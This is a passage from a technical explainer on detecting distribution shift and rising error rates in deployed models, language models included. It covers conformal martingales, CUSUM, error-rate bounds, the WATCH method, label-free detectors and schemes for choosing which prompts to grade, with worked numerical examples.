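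A common remedy is CUSUM, a method from the 1950s that compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, so old losses no longer count. This weakens the guarantee. With an alarm level of 10,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 prompts on average, but one will probably come eventually. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that an average can also hide early alarms. A monitor that gives its first false alarm at the 10th prompt half the time and at the 20,000th otherwise has an average above 10,000.

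Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts a new martingale at every prompt and gives later ones smaller weights. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of that time, and the chance of ever giving a false alarm remains limited. In one simulation with a late change, it detected the change about 350 times faster than the standard martingale.

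No method of betting can make up for a small calibration set, however. Vovk and colleagues saw the capital stop growing in some runs after the red wines had become a "new normal". Suppose that a monitor records only whether each prompt received a confident wrong answer, and that the rate rises from 10% to 15% right after 199 calibration prompts. The average logarithm of the capital can then never exceed

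199 · [0.10 · ln(0.10/0.15) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.85)] ≈ 2.2,

which corresponds to a capital of about 9. The reason is that a source with a constant rate of 15% could have produced the same record after a lucky start, and that source is exchangeable.

### Monitoring the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that operators should test for harm instead of change. Their monitor works as follows.

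1. From graded cases collected before launch, compute an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
3. After each new grade, compute a lower bound on the present error rate. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so that repeated looks do no harm.
4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The operators can also compare the error rate with a fixed limit instead of the original rate, so uncertainty in the calibration no longer matters. A simple version for a limit of 10% again uses a bet. The capital starts at 1, and the operators multiply it by 1.5 after a confident error and by 17/18 after any other prompt. At a true rate of 10%, the expected factor is 0.10 · 1.5 + 0.90 · 17/18 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. If the operators raise an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of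 ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

At a true error rate of 15%, this capital reaches 20 after about 250 graded prompts on average, as many as the one-off test needs. At 20%, it takes only about 85. At 12%, the capital shrinks and an alarm is unlikely, so the operators would need to add a more cautious bet whose capital grows even when the increase is small. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay is shorter when the error rate has risen more.

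Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and monitored for a rise of ten points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it may look like the mildest distortion to a person. They also monitored candidate sets for photographs with artificial fog, where only the densest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated five points. In both cases the monitor raised no alarm over obvious changes that did little damage.

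If a monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, a low early rate can delay detection of a later increase. For example, if the error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 prompts and then rises to 15%, the average takes another 400 prompts to reach 10%, and the monitor needs further evidence after that. Starting a new test at regular intervals shortens this delay but weakens the guarantee against false alarms.

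The other problem is dependence between prompts. Suppose one user sends 20 tax questions in a row and gets confident wrong answers to 11 of them. The capital is multiplied by 1.5¹¹ · (17/18)⁹, or about 52, so this user can set off the alarm even if the average rate of confident errors over all users is exactly 10%. If the operators place one bet per user, based on the share of that user's prompts with a confident error, the factor is only 1.25. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a similar concern about forecasting models that keep adapting to new data. The scores a monitor receives can be dependent, and adaptation can make this worse, so the monitor's own assumption of exchangeability fails.

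### Telling harmless from harmful shift

A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm even when users are no worse off. For example, a monitor of the text would detect the earlier switch to lower case, although the switch changes no answer or score. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which deals with language models that answer from retrieved documents, notes that such tests can react to score changes that do not change the misses. Operators may respond to a false alarm by taking the system offline or paying for 199 new grades.

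Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to avoid these alarms by combining two martingales. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at the scores of the correct answers, and once the inputs appear to have changed, it reweights the calibration cases with the method for covariate shift. There are three possible results:

- If only the input monitor reacts, the mix of cases has changed and reweighting has dealt with it.
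- If both react, the mix has changed too much for reweighting to work.
- If only the score monitor reacts, the inputs look the same, and Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift.

One test used records of medical spending in which the mix of people changed after 500 cases. The change was harmless, and the coverage of the unweighted prediction intervals rose. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. Weighting also made the intervals narrower while keeping coverage at its target.

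For harmful concept shifts, they compared detection speed with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the middle two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, false alarms are at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Error-rate test | Weighted martingale with restarts | Error-rate test with restarts |
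|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale is three to five times faster than the error-rate test under the strict guarantee, but with restarts the difference is small on two of the three datasets. It is probably faster because it uses the whole score, whereas the error-rate test uses only whether the interval missed. Podkopaev and Ramdas had judged standard martingales less favourably. In their simulations, most of these martingales failed to detect a sudden harmful shift that came after only 100 normal cases, and slow drifts looked much the same whether they were harmful or not. The results are compatible because a martingale needs a long normal period for comparison, which Prinster and colleagues provided by setting aside a third of each dataset for calibration.

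Their experiments used tables of numbers and small images, and they leave language models for future work. Reweighting for text also runs into the estimation problems described earlier. The current version of the paper corrects its main theorem by adding a missing condition, that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. This condition holds for the covariate-shift test in the experiments, but not for every kind of user feedback.

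Concept shift is also harder to diagnose with certainty in a language model. Lowering the sampling temperature changes the scores but not the prompts, so only the score monitor reacts, as it would after a change in tax law. Operators can tell the two apart by running a fixed set of old prompts every day. If the answers or scores change, the system has changed; otherwise, the correct answers have probably changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend measuring such effects before launch by reporting coverage under mismatched settings next to the usual figure.

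### What checks without grades cannot see

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that correct answers are usually unavailable when a detector has to decide, so many detectors use only the inputs. Inputs alone are enough to detect some failures, such as those caused by a change in temperature, which affects the scores, or by tax season, which changes the topics.

Concept shift may leave no trace in either, as in the earlier example of a new top rate of income tax. A monitor that uses only the prompts, answers and scores is equally likely to raise an alarm before and after such a change. Its chance of detecting the failure is no higher than its chance of a false alarm, whatever its design and however much data it collects.

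Methods that work without grades rely on an assumption instead. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift, so a rise in predicted fraud reports means there are more fraud reports. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. It reports good detection of covariate, label and temporal shifts on real data. But an estimator trained on last year's grades would still count last year's tax rate as correct. Zhang, Cai and colleagues object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to validate and that the methods typically need large samples.

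### Choosing which prompts to grade

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a few true grades and many cheap ones from a model. The estimate of the error rate is

model's rate on ungraded prompts + (true rate − model's rate) on graded prompts.

Suppose a model judge finds confident errors on 11% of 5,000 ungraded prompts. On a random sample graded by both people and the judge, people find 14% and the judge finds 10%. The estimate is 11 + (14 − 10) = 15%. The term in brackets removes the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. If the judge and the people disagree on only 5% of prompts, 125 human grades give about as precise an estimate as 250 would without the judge. Zhang and colleagues turn this estimate into a monitor that allows repeated checks. They report faster detection than with human grades alone on image, language-model and telecommunications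 tasks. The method also detects concept shift, provided the human grades are current and the graded prompts are a random sample.

Operators can save money by grading only the prompts that the system answered. This is enough to measure the confident-error rate, as long as they multiply the share of wrong answers by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 69%, 173 graded answers give about as much information about the confident-error rate as 250 graded prompts. But without grades for the withheld answers, operators cannot tell whether the system abstains too often or justify a lower threshold.

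Recalibrating on these grades as if they came from all prompts makes the threshold too strict. In the example system, 138 calibration prompts have an answer above 0.57, and 19 of these are wrong. The rule allows only 12 errors for n = 138, so the threshold rises to 0.68. If the operators repeat this with the 118 prompts that the system now answers, the rule allows 10 errors and the threshold rises to 0.80. The system then answers 45% of prompts instead of 69%, although neither the prompts nor the model has changed.

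Grading only disputed answers causes a worse bias. Suppose the system gives 690 answers to 1,000 prompts and 100 of them are wrong. Users dispute 30 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. Graders find that half of the disputed answers are wrong, which is a poor estimate of the true error rate of 10% of all prompts. If the model then starts to repeat a popular misconception, errors can double without any more disputes, because users who share the misconception don't notice them. Using disagreement between two models to detect errors has the same weakness when both learned the misconception from similar training data.

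Disputed answers can still be part of a fair estimate if the operators also grade a random sample of the undisputed ones. They could grade all 60 disputed answers and one in ten of the 630 undisputed ones. If they find 30 errors in the first group and 7 in the second, the estimate is 30 + 7 · 10 = 100 errors, or 10% of prompts, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Grading the same number of answers, 123, chosen at random from all answers would give a standard error of about 2.0 points. Grading disputed answers first is a good way to find errors that need fixing, but a plain random sample measures the error rate more precisely here.
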